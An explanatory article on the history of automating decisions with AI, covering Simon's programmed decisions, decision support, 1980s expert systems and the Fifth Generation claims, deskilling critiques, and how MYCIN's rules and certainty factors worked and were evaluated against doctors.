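# Automating decisions with AI: the claim that decision making would be industrialised

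## What did it mean to automate a decision?

Automated decision making is the use of machines to reach conclusions that people used to reach, such as whether to grant a loan, when to reorder stock or which drug to recommend. Businesses began to hand some of this work to computers in the 1950s. In the 1980s and 1990s, advocates of expert systems (programs that apply the rules of human specialists to the facts of a case) argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would take over decisions, as machines had already taken over much manual and clerical work. They claimed that decision making would be industrialised, meaning that an organisation would produce decisions as a factory produces goods, in volume, uniformly and cheaply, with the skill built into the equipment. This raised the question of how far anyone could rely on such decisions without a person checking them.

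The idea that mental work might be organised like factory work is older than the computer. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, retells a story about the French mathematician Prony, who read Adam Smith on the division of labour and realised that he could calculate logarithm tables the same way. Charles Babbage, the English designer of an early mechanical computer, told the story in the 1830s and concluded that dividing mental work into steps saves money, because an employer can buy exactly the skill each step needs and doesn't have to pay an accomplished mathematician to do simple sums. Babbage also suggested that a machine might do some of the steps.

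### One loan application

Decisions can also be divided into steps. When a woman applies for a loan of $10,000, someone at the lender has to gather facts about her income, her debts and her record with earlier loans. Someone then has to weigh those facts, for example by setting a good salary against two missed payments, and choose whether to lend, refuse or offer less. Finally, someone has to carry out the decision by sending a letter and transferring any money the lender has agreed to lend.

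A machine can take over any of these steps without the others. A computer can fetch the credit file and print it for a loan officer. It can weigh facts about the applicant with a scorecard, a formula that adds up points for them, and leave the officer to decide how to use the total. It can make the choice by comparing the total with a cut-off, while a clerk still signs the letter. Or it can do everything, so that the applicant gets her money or a refusal before any bank employee has seen her name.

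The statement that a bank has "automated its lending" therefore leaves out much that matters to an applicant, including who makes the choice and whether anyone can stop the act. Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. In decision automation, the software's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Langlois draws a similar line for physical work. A tool amplifies a worker's skill, while a machine takes over the task and leaves people to tend, maintain and design it. Carpenters still build houses with tools, for example, but machines make plywood. He adds that a machine rarely repeats the old human routine, because engineers usually have to redesign the work to suit it. In lending, a form with fixed boxes replaces a face-to-face conversation.

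### Simon's distinction and his forecast

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist who helped to found AI research, described which decisions were suited to automation in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Gorry and Scott Morton quote his definitions at length in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and routine, and that the organisation has a definite procedure for it, so that nobody has to treat each case afresh. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. The problem may be new, its structure may be elusive, or it may matter so much that it "deserves a custom-tailored treatment". Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum. The term "programmed" did not imply a computer, since clerks who follow a manual also make programmed decisions.

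He also divided decision making into phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one. Any phase can contain whole decisions of its own. A loan is an easy case under this scheme because the application shows that a decision is due and the bank settled the possible answers long ago, so little remains except to weigh them and choose one.

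In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, an essay of about 1966, Klahr and Leavitt used payroll to explain why programmed decisions pass so readily to computers. Long before computers, a large manufacturer had to split the payroll job into prescribed steps, assign each step to a particular role and fix who passed what to whom. The firm had in effect written a program that people carried out, so a computer program could replace the whole structure. Klahr and Leavitt thought that new tasks tend to enter a firm at the top, ill defined, and that managers make them more definite before passing them down. If that is right, firms keep producing programmed decisions as a by-product of ordinary management.

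Simon expected computers to go further. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell and quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he announced that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". In a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. The two men expected the changes they foresaw within about ten years. Operations research, the application of mathematics to management, had dealt with decisions that reduce to systematic calculation. Research on heuristics, rules of thumb that make a problem manageable through good but fallible guesses, had shown, as they understood it, that judgement was a process researchers could study and program, so they expected it to extend the computer's reach to judgement and intuition.

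A second text of 1960, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", looked ahead to 1985 and drew mainly on the economic idea of comparative advantage, that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if one party is better at everything. Simon, as quoted by Langlois, held that people had already lost most of their advantage as a source of power and in many tasks that combined eye, brain and hand in simple, repetitive sequences. They kept their greatest advantage in flexible, general problem solving, in the flexible use of senses and hands, and in legs that could carry them over rough ground. The abstract of RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) contains a similar argument, that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

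Assessments of Simon as a forecaster differ. Langlois finds that the predictions in the essay on the corporation "hold up remarkably well", unlike his better-known ones about progress in AI. According to an annotated reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, he was wrong about the long-term impact of computerisation, "but everyone was". Langlois's view deserves more weight because he gives reasons and the reading list makes only a passing remark, though this applies only to the claim he is defending. Simon's 1957 predictions did not come true within the ten years he gave them. The argument from comparative advantage doesn't depend on a date, and it allows for a firm preferring to pay a person to make a decision that a machine could make.

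### The middle manager

In their 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article "Management in the 1980's", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made the forecast that most alarmed office workers. They expected computers and management science to change the structure of most corporations and the role of top executives. Crowston and Malone (1987), in *Information Technology and Work Organization*, summarise the prediction as the demise of middle management.

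Leavitt returned to the subject eight years later in the essay with Klahr, pointing out that it was still only 1966, not 1986. They wrote that computers had affected many routine jobs at the lower levels but had hardly touched top managers. The effects in between were unclear, but "certainly middle line managers have not been swept away". Information was moving to the centre of firms, but it was much less clear that decisions were. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later article in *Management Science*, describes thirty years of inconsistent findings about information technology's effect on middle managers. Nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and some observers attributed this to information technology, yet earlier studies had indicated that it increased the number of middle managers.

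Part of the trouble was that "automation" could mean several things. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a reply from the period, answered yes if the word meant systems planning, investment in the latest machines, or mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. All three could happen without computers taking over any of managers' decisions.

### The rival aim: supporting the decider

Some computer scientists wanted a different role for the computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for a partnership between people and computers. He complained that in large computer-centred systems the remaining people were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing the work that engineers had found infeasible to automate.

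Gorry and Scott Morton, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned that aim into something managers could use. They renamed Simon's two poles "structured" and "unstructured", so that the terms would describe the problem and not the computer. In a fully structured problem, rules cover the intelligence, the design and the choice. Their example was reordering stock when demand, delivery times and costs are predictable. Stock falling to a set level signals that a decision is due, a formula produces the answer, and the system adopts it automatically.

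The standard formula for the economic order quantity leaves little for a person to do. Suppose a firm uses 1,000 units of a part each year, pays $20 to place an order and pays $4 to keep one unit in stock for a year. If it orders Q units at a time, it spends 20 × 1,000/Q on orders and 4 × Q/2 on storage, because stock averages half an order. The total is smallest at Q = √(2 × 1,000 × 20 / 4), which is 100 units.

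Gorry and Scott Morton observed that nearly all business computing had gone into decisions of this sort, and that it had made almost no difference to the decisions that occupied senior managers, such as mergers or new products. They argued that more data would not help much, because most managers already had plenty of information but only primitive ways of thinking about it. Many simply extrapolated from the past. They thought managers needed a model of the problem that they could explore at a terminal. If one or two of Simon's phases could not be reduced to rules, the manager would handle those and the computer would handle the rest. Gorry and Scott Morton called such software "Management Decision Systems", but the field soon settled on "decision support systems".

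Gorry and Scott Morton also saw that unstructured decisions can become structured. Reordering stock had once been the work of a well-paid middle manager whose skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971, a formula did better on average than most people for standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton denied that this meant replacing managers, arguing that for every problem solved there were ten more waiting. But that did not guarantee that the manager who used to reorder the stock would be given one of them. They also conceded that their own approach hastened the shift, because to support a decision, an analyst must first work out and write down how the manager makes it, which makes the decision a candidate for automation.

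Expert systems extended that work of writing down to the knowledge of specialists. Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), in *Expert Systems*, a report for clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, defined an expert system as a computer system that contains organised knowledge, both factual and heuristic, about a specific area of human expertise, and that can produce inferences for the user. Knowledge engineers draw the knowledge out of the specialists and put it into a form that the program can use. This knowledge is stored in the knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, applies it to the case at hand. Chang and colleagues described expert systems as helping with difficult decisions by suggesting possible solutions, which is decision support. But the same rules could also automate a decision, for example if a bank connected the program's conclusion to its payment system.

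### Four arrangements, and when a person looks

There are many positions between pure advice and pure automation. In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything up to the point of execution. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it carries the action out unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Four arrangements cover most decisions in business and government.

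| Arrangement | A loan application | Nearest levels of 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The program recommends refusal and an officer decides | 2 to 5 |
| It decides unless a person objects | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless an officer stops it | 6 |
| It decides routine cases and refers exceptions | The program settles small loans with clear scores and sends an officer the rest | A mixture, case by case |
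| It decides alone | The program settles every application | 7 to 10 |

A bank officer may see the same screen and the same recommendation whether the program only advises her or she has a right to object. The difference matters when she is too distracted or busy to respond, because the bank then makes no decision under the first arrangement but follows the program's recommendation under the second. Referral of exceptions has a different weakness. People set the limits in advance, but the program applies them and so determines which cases a person sees. The officer therefore never sees an application that looks routine but isn't.

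Human review of a machine's decision can happen before the decision takes effect or afterwards. If the program only advises, a person always reviews its output first, at least formally. If it decides alone, people can review its decisions only afterwards, through an applicant's appeal or an auditor's sample. If it decides routine cases and refers exceptions to officers, they review the exceptions beforehand and the routine cases later, if at all.

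Reviewing decisions before they take effect can prevent harm, but it reduces the savings from automation. At six minutes each, a thousand applications a day take a hundred hours to review, which is a full day's work for more than twelve officers. Reviewing decisions afterwards costs less, but it catches errors unevenly. People who get loans they cannot afford seldom appeal, and the bank finds out when they stop paying. People who are wrongly refused may appeal, but if they do not, the bank may never discover the error, because it has no repayment record to check the refusal against. Later review is also less useful for decisions that cannot be reversed, such as giving a patient a drug, than for those that can be changed the following week, such as refusing a loan.

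## Who said AI would industrialise decision making, and what did they claim?

The phrase "industrialisation of decision making" appears to be a later label. The advocates of the 1980s wrote about mass-producing intelligent machines and packaging knowledge for sale. The best known were Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led one of the groups that pioneered expert systems, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. Their book *The Fifth Generation* appeared in 1983, and they repeated its main argument in a computing magazine article, also called *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). Feigenbaum also had a commercial interest in the subject. He had helped to found Teknowledge, a company that built expert systems, as Lehmann-Haupt (1983) mentioned in a newspaper review of the book.

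Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared the AI of their day with the motor car of 1890. A few pioneers had built working machines by hand, and the Japanese now intended to do what Henry Ford had done, by improving the design and producing it in large numbers. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also compared knowledge with "energy, food, or manufactured goods", which countries package and sell. The first comparison is about making computers, and the second is about supplying the knowledge they contain. The argument extends to decisions because a program that holds an expert's knowledge can apply it to any number of cases.

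Writers of the period used the word "industrialization" for things other than decision making. Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge used it in 1984, in a passage quoted by Gaines (2000) in *Knowledge Science and Technology*. He dated the "industrialization of knowledge engineering" to 1981, when a Stanford research project gave rise to two companies, so he meant that a university craft had become a business. The closest book title is Noah Kennedy's *The Industrialization of Intelligence* (1989), which Harris (1990) discussed in *Book Review*, written for the *Journal of Information Technology*. *An Intellectual History of AI*, by Simos, Konstantis and colleagues, compares two periods of debate about AI and finds that writers in the earlier one mostly discussed a "post-industrial" society. Talk of industrialisation came back later, with the idea of a fourth industrial revolution.

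Feigenbaum and McCorduck also believed that the industrial age was ending. They pointed out that farming had employed nearly 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 but only 3 per cent by the 1980s. Labour economists expected manufacturing to shrink in the same way within fifty years, from 25 per cent of workers to 4 or 5 per cent. Most people would then work in services or with information, so a country could grow much richer only by making that work more productive. They claimed that intelligent computers would raise the output of these workers, professionals as much as billing clerks, "by orders of magnitude". This was their version of the argument that automation would move from manual to mental work, and they expected the number of knowledge workers to rise.

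### The Japanese project

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would converse in ordinary language, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. According to Feigenbaum and McCorduck, the government planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to match or double that sum. A research institute called ICOT opened in Tokyo the following April. Its forty researchers came from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories, and its director insisted that they all be under thirty-five.

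Feigenbaum and McCorduck presented the project as a threat to American leadership in computing and much else. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* (1983) lists the responses they considered, from doing nothing to a joint venture with Japan. They preferred a national laboratory for knowledge technology. American institutions were soon spending heavily on the field. Hayes-Roth, in *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a survey of the American industry from about 1984, mentions a five-year, $500 million programme at the Department of Defense and a research consortium formed by IBM's main competitors. Clocksin, in *Giving 'em the Business*, thought the prospect of international competition had set off promotion as fervent as that which had raised impossible expectations in the 1960s. By 1985, as Gaines recalls, more than 7,500 people were attending the main international AI conference.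 Sales of expert systems were projected that year to grow elevenfold by 1990, which does not seem to have happened.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was more cautious. In a review of *The Fifth Generation*, McCarthy (1983) agreed that expert systems were beginning to produce results that companies would pay for, and he expected the Japanese to succeed in building the new hardware. But he doubted that they could shift computing towards the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because some of their goals, such as common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". His objection applies directly to automated decisions, because people use common sense to notice when a case doesn't fit the rules.

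The project seems to have mattered more as a stimulus than as a source of technology. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote about it again in a second book, with the knowledge engineer H. Penny Nii. According to a review in *Book Reviews*, they reported that the Japanese companies doing well with expert systems made little use of ICOT's research and relied on American tools.

### Five claims in one

The claim that AI would industrialise decision making combines five claims: knowledge engineers can extract an expert's skill; a firm can copy that skill cheaply; the copies will treat like cases alike; they will work faster and at lower cost than people; and the firm can rely on their decisions without checking each one. A manager could accept any of the first four and still reject the last.

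Hayes-Roth gave the fullest account of extracting knowledge. He argued that expert systems turn both book knowledge and private know-how into a form that people can inspect and that can do valuable work. He also estimated that knowledge engineers had doubled their productivity, measured in hours of work per rule, about every two years for fifteen years, which implies a roughly 180-fold increase. He thought expert competence in a narrow area took 500 to 1,000 rules, and the expertise of a whole profession about 10,000.

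His advice on choosing a problem shows how selective the claim was. He told knowledge engineers to look for problems that experts could solve over the telephone in three minutes to three hours, and to rule out any where experts disagreed about the correct answer. Deciding on a company merger fails at least two of these tests, because it takes far longer than three hours and experts often disagree about whether a merger is wise. Diagnosing a fault in a standard machine may pass them all.

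Hayes-Roth argued for cheap copying by comparing expert systems with printed books. Printing had spread knowledge widely for nearly five hundred years, but readers still had to interpret it and then train and practise for years before they could use it. An expert system would apply the knowledge as well as store it. A company could send the diagnostic methods of a master mechanic in Dayton, Ohio, to its service centres around the world, or keep a perfume maker's knowledge of blending after he retired. Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined this on a national scale. Lehmann-Haupt quotes their proposal for a centre that would carry out "a gathering up of all knowledge" and distribute it far more cheaply, quickly and widely than before. Of the five claims, cheap copying is the easiest to accept, because a second copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. But the copies are useful only if the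 knowledge engineers captured the expert's skill in the original program.

Consistency was also a selling point. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) has a chapter called "Quality and Consistency in Decision Making", with cases from American Express, a Japanese life insurer, a British pension adviser and a Japanese bank. In *Artificial intelligence in business II*, O'Leary and Kingston (1994) listed consistency of judgement first among firms' reasons for developing such systems.

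They also explained why a program could fail to provide consistency. One financial planning system contained a rule that favoured investment in high technology if the client paid tax at 50 per cent, the market had risen "recently" and the client managed his assets "carefully". The user had to decide whether the last two conditions held. One adviser might count only the past week as recent and another the past year, so the program would apply the same rules to two different descriptions of one client. When O'Leary gave students and business consultants identical situations to enter into an expert system, some of them interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways, and expert judges also came to different conclusions. If a rule is wrong, every copy of the program will also repeat the error.

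Hayes-Roth argued that expert systems would pay for themselves. He wrote that a typical system might raise average performance on a task by a factor of two to ten. In his example, a firm that handled 10,000 cases a year, with the improvement worth £100 in each, would gain £1 million a year. This gain comes from better decisions, whereas the comparison with factories suggests cheaper ones.

Hayes-Roth called numbers of this size "quite typical", but few systems existed to support this. By his own estimate, American organisations in 1984 were developing about 70 prototypes, putting 15 systems into use and maintaining 10. His strongest example was a computer manufacturer's report that one program for configuring orders saved it $10 million a year. He also cited a forecast by the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that a drilling adviser would cut its total drilling costs by more than one per cent.

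### Would anyone check the decisions?

The advocates were least explicit about whether firms could do without human review. Hayes-Roth called the commercial expert system an "artificial advisor", which suggests that a person would still make the decision. But he also recommended the technology for process control, safety systems and weapons because it could apply know-how very quickly. Nobody can review each decision when a system has to react within a second, so he implied that firms and armies would rely on the machine for these uses.

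He also wrote that the expert system of the day was "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with a human expert. It could not reason from first principles, draw on common sense or learn from experience. In his method, the expert would criticise the program's solutions and reasoning during development, and the engineers would then test it on new cases. These checks came before the program went into use, much as a factory might inspect a new machine but not every item it makes. Such checks are enough if later cases resemble the test cases, which is hard to guarantee for a program that lacks common sense.

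Feigenbaum and McCorduck came closest to claiming that nobody would need to check the decisions when they discussed war. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted the passages in a hostile review for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. They attributed Israel's destruction of 79 Syrian aircraft, without losses of its own, largely to people's skill in managing an electronic battle. "In the future, it can and will be done by computer," they wrote. They also described smart weapons with "zero probability of error" as an objective. A person who checked such a weapon's decisions would have no errors to find. But neither the objective nor a battle managed by people shows that anyone could build such a weapon or that a computer could have managed the battle.

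Weizenbaum worried mainly that people might give up "their right and responsibility to determine their own values" in exchange for the conveniences that computers offered. This objection would apply even if computers made no errors, because it concerns who should decide.

O'Leary and Kingston made the broadest statement about business. They wrote that databases and spreadsheets had given decision makers better access to information, and that AI promised to go further by taking over "some or all of the decision making process". If a machine took over the whole process, firms would be relying on its decisions without reviewing each one first. O'Leary and Kingston did not say that firms could do this safely. They thought developers should test a system against the expert whose knowledge it contained, and warned that ambiguous judgements made this difficult.

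In a later example, Gaines quotes engineers at the drug company Eli Lilly, whose fermentation plant trusted an expert system with part of the work of a specialist named Phil. For a few weeks Phil compared the system's conclusions with his own from the same data. Once he was satisfied, the system took over this one narrow task without routine checks, saving him 40 hours a month. It paged him or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or could not reach a firm conclusion. Phil retired in 1993, leaving the plant with the program but without the expert who had checked its conclusions.

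### What reviewers made of the success stories

By 1988 the advocates could point to systems in use. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii's second book has case studies of more than twenty organisations, and the *Knowledge Engineering Review* printed four reviews of it in 1989. The most favourable reviewer in *Book Reviews* accepted that the companies had achieved tenfold productivity gains and recommended the book to every corporate executive in America. The same reviewer described some of the programs as decision support systems, so even this enthusiast did not take the book as proof that companies had handed decisions over entirely.

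A reviewer in *Book Reviews* quoted an executive at Du Pont, the chemical company, who said that 70 expert systems in routine use had returned on average seven times the money spent on them. A typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. These two statements are compatible if a month of work cost about $14,000, roughly a seventh of $100,000. At $100,000 each, the 70 systems would save about $7 million a year.

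Another review in *Book Reviews* gives different totals for the same company: more than 200 systems and a return of about $10 million over four years, or $2.5 million a year. The two accounts may not conflict, since many of the 200 systems may have been new or seldom used and the $10 million may be net of costs. But neither reviewer explains the difference, and both sets of figures came from the company.

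Ed Mahler of Du Pont argued for building many small programs, and a program that takes a month to write is unlikely to contain a senior specialist's judgement. So Du Pont's experience is better evidence that firms could profit from writing down modest pieces of know-how than that machines could take over experts' decisions.

The reviewers' main complaint was that the book included no failures. Feigenbaum had told a British newspaper that the authors wanted to include some but couldn't find any. The reviewer who reported this in *Book Reviews* worked for one of the companies the book praised, and pointed out that some of that company's prototypes had never become useful systems. Firms prefer to talk about their successes, and twenty success stories could come from twenty-five attempted projects or five hundred. A manager can learn from such a book that success is possible, but not how likely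 it is.

The reviewer in the harshest of the *Book Reviews* called the book "anecdotal rather than explanatory" and said that for every system dealing with real problems, there were many that were demonstrators at best. The reviewer also asked whether the programs merely selected from a fixed set of outcomes, and whether a programmer could have written them as ordinary algorithms. If so, the savings were real but had little to do with AI. They would have come from the older kind of automation, in which a firm writes out a procedure and a computer follows it.

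### The same analogy from the workers' side

The Los Angeles Times reviewer liked *The Rise of the Expert Company* overall but found only "one vague paragraph" on what would happen to the people whose work the programs took over. Critics of automation had been writing about that question for years, and they also compared mental work with factory work.

Their argument starts from Babbage's point that dividing up mental work saves an employer money on skill. An expert system extends this saving. Suppose a bank pays a senior officer to judge difficult loans. If a program contains her rules, a junior clerk can enter the facts and read out the answer, and the bank no longer needs to pay for her judgement on each case. O'Leary and Kingston listed "delegating tasks downward" among firms' reasons for building such systems.

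Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist, developed the argument in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). Cooley, who had worked as a designer at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, argued that computers were doing to designers what factory methods had done to craftsmen. Managers could divide up the work, speed it up and transfer the skill from the worker to the machine, which critics call deskilling. Ownership of the skill also changes. A perfume maker who left used to take his knowledge with him, but once he has helped to put it into a program, his employer can keep it.

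The advocates described the same transfer as an advantage. The most favourable of the *Book Reviews* praised the authors for showing executives that a company's knowledge is an asset which expert systems can put to use across the business. The two sides therefore largely agree about what happens to the skill but disagree about who gains. That depends partly on whether the expert shares in the savings and what work the firm finds for her next.

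Shoshana Zuboff of the Harvard Business School argued that deskilling was not inevitable. Her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) distinguished between using computers to "automate" and using them to "informate". A computer that takes over a task also produces a record of how the work is going. Managers can keep this information to themselves and leave workers to follow instructions, or share it and give workers more to understand and decide.

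Expert systems could be used either way, because many could explain their conclusions. A mechanic far from Dayton might just replace the part the program identifies, or she might read the explanation each time and gradually learn to diagnose the fault herself. Her employer has a reason to prefer the first, since companies often bought expert systems because they could not recruit or train enough skilled people, and learning takes up paid time. But if she only follows instructions, she will find it hard to notice when the program is wrong. A firm that saves money on skill this way may also lose the people who could have reviewed the program's decisions.

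## How was an expert's judgement turned into a program?

The claims about cheap copies, consistency and speed depended on knowledge engineers getting an expert's skill into a program. The best-documented attempt is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. By 1984 it had about 500 rules, at the bottom of the range Hayes-Roth gave for competence in a narrow area.

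The Stanford researchers had learned from DENDRAL, an earlier program for analysing chemical compounds, to keep knowledge separate from the code that uses it. In the first version of DENDRAL, the atomic weight of carbon was written into a function, and a programmer had to change the function to add a new element. The team put MYCIN's medical knowledge into separate rules, expecting this to make the knowledge easier to collect and correct. It did, but "not to the extent we had hoped", they wrote in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 book on MYCIN.

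### From interviews to rules

The work began with choosing a narrow task. *Designing Expert Systems in a Business Environment* (Clifford, Jarke and Lucas, 1985) describes how the researchers did this at a large life insurance company, where underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant and at what price. The initial interest was in a program for policies worth millions of dollars, but a committee decided those, and its deliberations looked too complex to capture. The researchers instead chose the smaller policies that underwriters handled alone in district offices. Their expert was a senior underwriter who could approve policies of up to about $250,000. They left out the handwritten reports from applicants' doctors, which even he found difficult to read, so the program would cover only part of an underwriter's job.

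The researchers met with the expert for six months before they wrote any code. He started by describing his work in general terms, but they soon asked him to bring in applications and talk through his decision on each one. The MYCIN team also found the early conversations the hardest part. A knowledge engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably too loose for solving difficult problems. A real case helps because the expert has to say what he would do next and why.

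These conversations showed that underwriting consisted of two decisions. The underwriter first chose what information to request, such as a medical examination or a driving record. Each request cost money and took time, and the insurer could lose the customer to a competitor if it answered slowly. Once the information arrived, the underwriter added up points for the applicant's medical conditions and placed the applicant in a price category.

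Developers then wrote what the expert said as rules. The 1974 version of MYCIN let them type a rule in restricted English. One example in *Knowledge Engineering* is a rule about bacteria from a patient's blood that are rod-shaped, grow without oxygen and are "gram-negative", meaning they do not hold a standard laboratory stain. If the doctor also thinks they entered through the gut, they are probably bacteroides. MYCIN prompted the developer to rate the certainty of this conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10, and the developer typed 9. MYCIN then printed its own version of the rule for the developer to approve.

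After that the team worked in a loop. The expert proposed a new or changed rule, and the knowledge engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that it had not made any previously correct answers wrong. If it had, they discussed the problem and revised the rule. Otherwise, the expert tried the program on new cases until it made a mistake, which led to the next change. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had produced no problems. The team kept a library of test cases and ran many of them overnight.

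Other developers worked less systematically. According to *Life cycles in software and knowledge engineering*, a review of commercial practice, companies had no agreed method for developing these systems and mostly built small programs for diagnosing faults or symptoms.

### Running the rules forwards and backwards

An inference engine can apply the same rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the facts and draws every conclusion that the rules allow. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it. *System Development*, a set of course notes, advised developers to find out which way the expert reasons before choosing a direction.

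Here are three invented rules, loosely modelled on the insurance study:

1. If the policy is for more than $200,000, order a background report.
2. If there is an order for a background report, request the driving record.
3. If the driving record shows an arrest for drunk driving, send the application to a senior underwriter.

Suppose an application arrives for a policy of $220,000. A forward-chaining program compares this fact with the rules and finds that rule 1 applies, so it orders the background report. The order is a new fact that makes rule 2 apply, so the program requests the driving record. No further rule applies yet, so the program waits. When the record arrives and shows an arrest, rule 3 applies and the program sends the application to a senior underwriter. Forward chaining suits work in which most of the facts arrive together and the program has to assemble a result from them.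 XCON, the program that configured orders for a computer manufacturer, worked this way.

MYCIN mainly chained backwards. Suppose it is testing whether the organism is a bacteroides. It finds the rule above, which could establish this, and checks the conditions one at a time. It asks the doctor where the culture came from, and she types "blood". It asks about the stain, the shape and the need for oxygen, and her answers all fit. The remaining condition is that the bacteria entered through the gut. Suppose another rule (invented here) concludes this if the patient has recently had bowel surgery. The program makes the point of entry its new goal and asks about surgery. If the doctor answers yes, it can conclude that the bacteria probably came from the gut, and so that the organism is probably a bacteroides. If she had said at the start that the culture came from somewhere other than the blood,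 the program would have dropped the first rule without asking the remaining questions.

Backward chaining saves the doctor from entering facts irrelevant to the case. But the rules also determine the program's questions, so the doctor may never get a chance to report a fact that no rule uses.

### What a certainty of 0.8 means

The specialists who advised the MYCIN team rarely spoke in absolute terms. They would say that a finding "suggests" a disease or "lends credence to" it. The team therefore attached a certainty factor to each uncertain conclusion, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how strongly the evidence counts for or against it. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, the team gave the formula for combining two factors, X and Y, that both support the same conclusion:

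X + Y × (1 − X)

If one rule supports a diagnosis at 0.6 and another supports it at 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order of the rules makes no difference, and no amount of uncertain evidence can raise the total above 1.

Other formulas dealt with doubt about a rule's conditions. If a rule has several conditions, the program multiplies the certainty of the least certain one by the rule's factor. In the bacteroides example, if the doctor is sure of everything except the point of entry, which has a certainty of 0.7, the conclusion gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. MYCIN generally treated a condition at 0.2 or below as unknown, to avoid wasting questions on very weak possibilities.

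The 0.8 in the first example is a certainty factor, which Heckerman explained in the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* represents a change in belief. It does not mean that 80 per cent of patients with these findings have the disease, because that probability also depends on how likely the disease was before anyone looked at the evidence. Heckerman showed that the combining formula agrees with probability theory if a positive factor stands for (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if she doesn't.

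On this reading, a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, as before. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds of disease by five. If half of all such patients have the disease, the odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of about 83 per cent. If only one patient in a hundred has it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of less than 5 per cent. A doctor who read 0.8 as "80 per cent" would be nearly right in the first case but would greatly overestimate the probability in the second.

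Some of the confusion came from the team's original definition of a certainty factor. If a conclusion had been very unlikely before the evidence, its factor was close to its probability after the evidence. But *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that this definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used for combining factors. The experts' numbers could also combine how likely an infection was with how much harm it could do. For patients with burns, for example, the team gave a high weight to *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics, partly because failing to treat it could be fatal.

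The formula also assumes that, once we know whether the conclusion is true, each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Heckerman's example was the news after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died each carry a factor of 0.5, together they give 0.875, even if all three reporters relied on the same source and so provide only one piece of evidence. Heckerman later reviewed the limits of certainty factors with Edward Shortliffe, who had developed them with Bruce Buchanan. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, they recommended belief networks, which rest on probability theory and record which facts depend on which.

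### MYCIN against the doctors

The MYCIN team tested whether the program gave good advice despite these faults. An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of each recommendation from the judges.

A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers ran the program on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The human participants could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth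 set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which were put in a standard format and random order, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
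|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |
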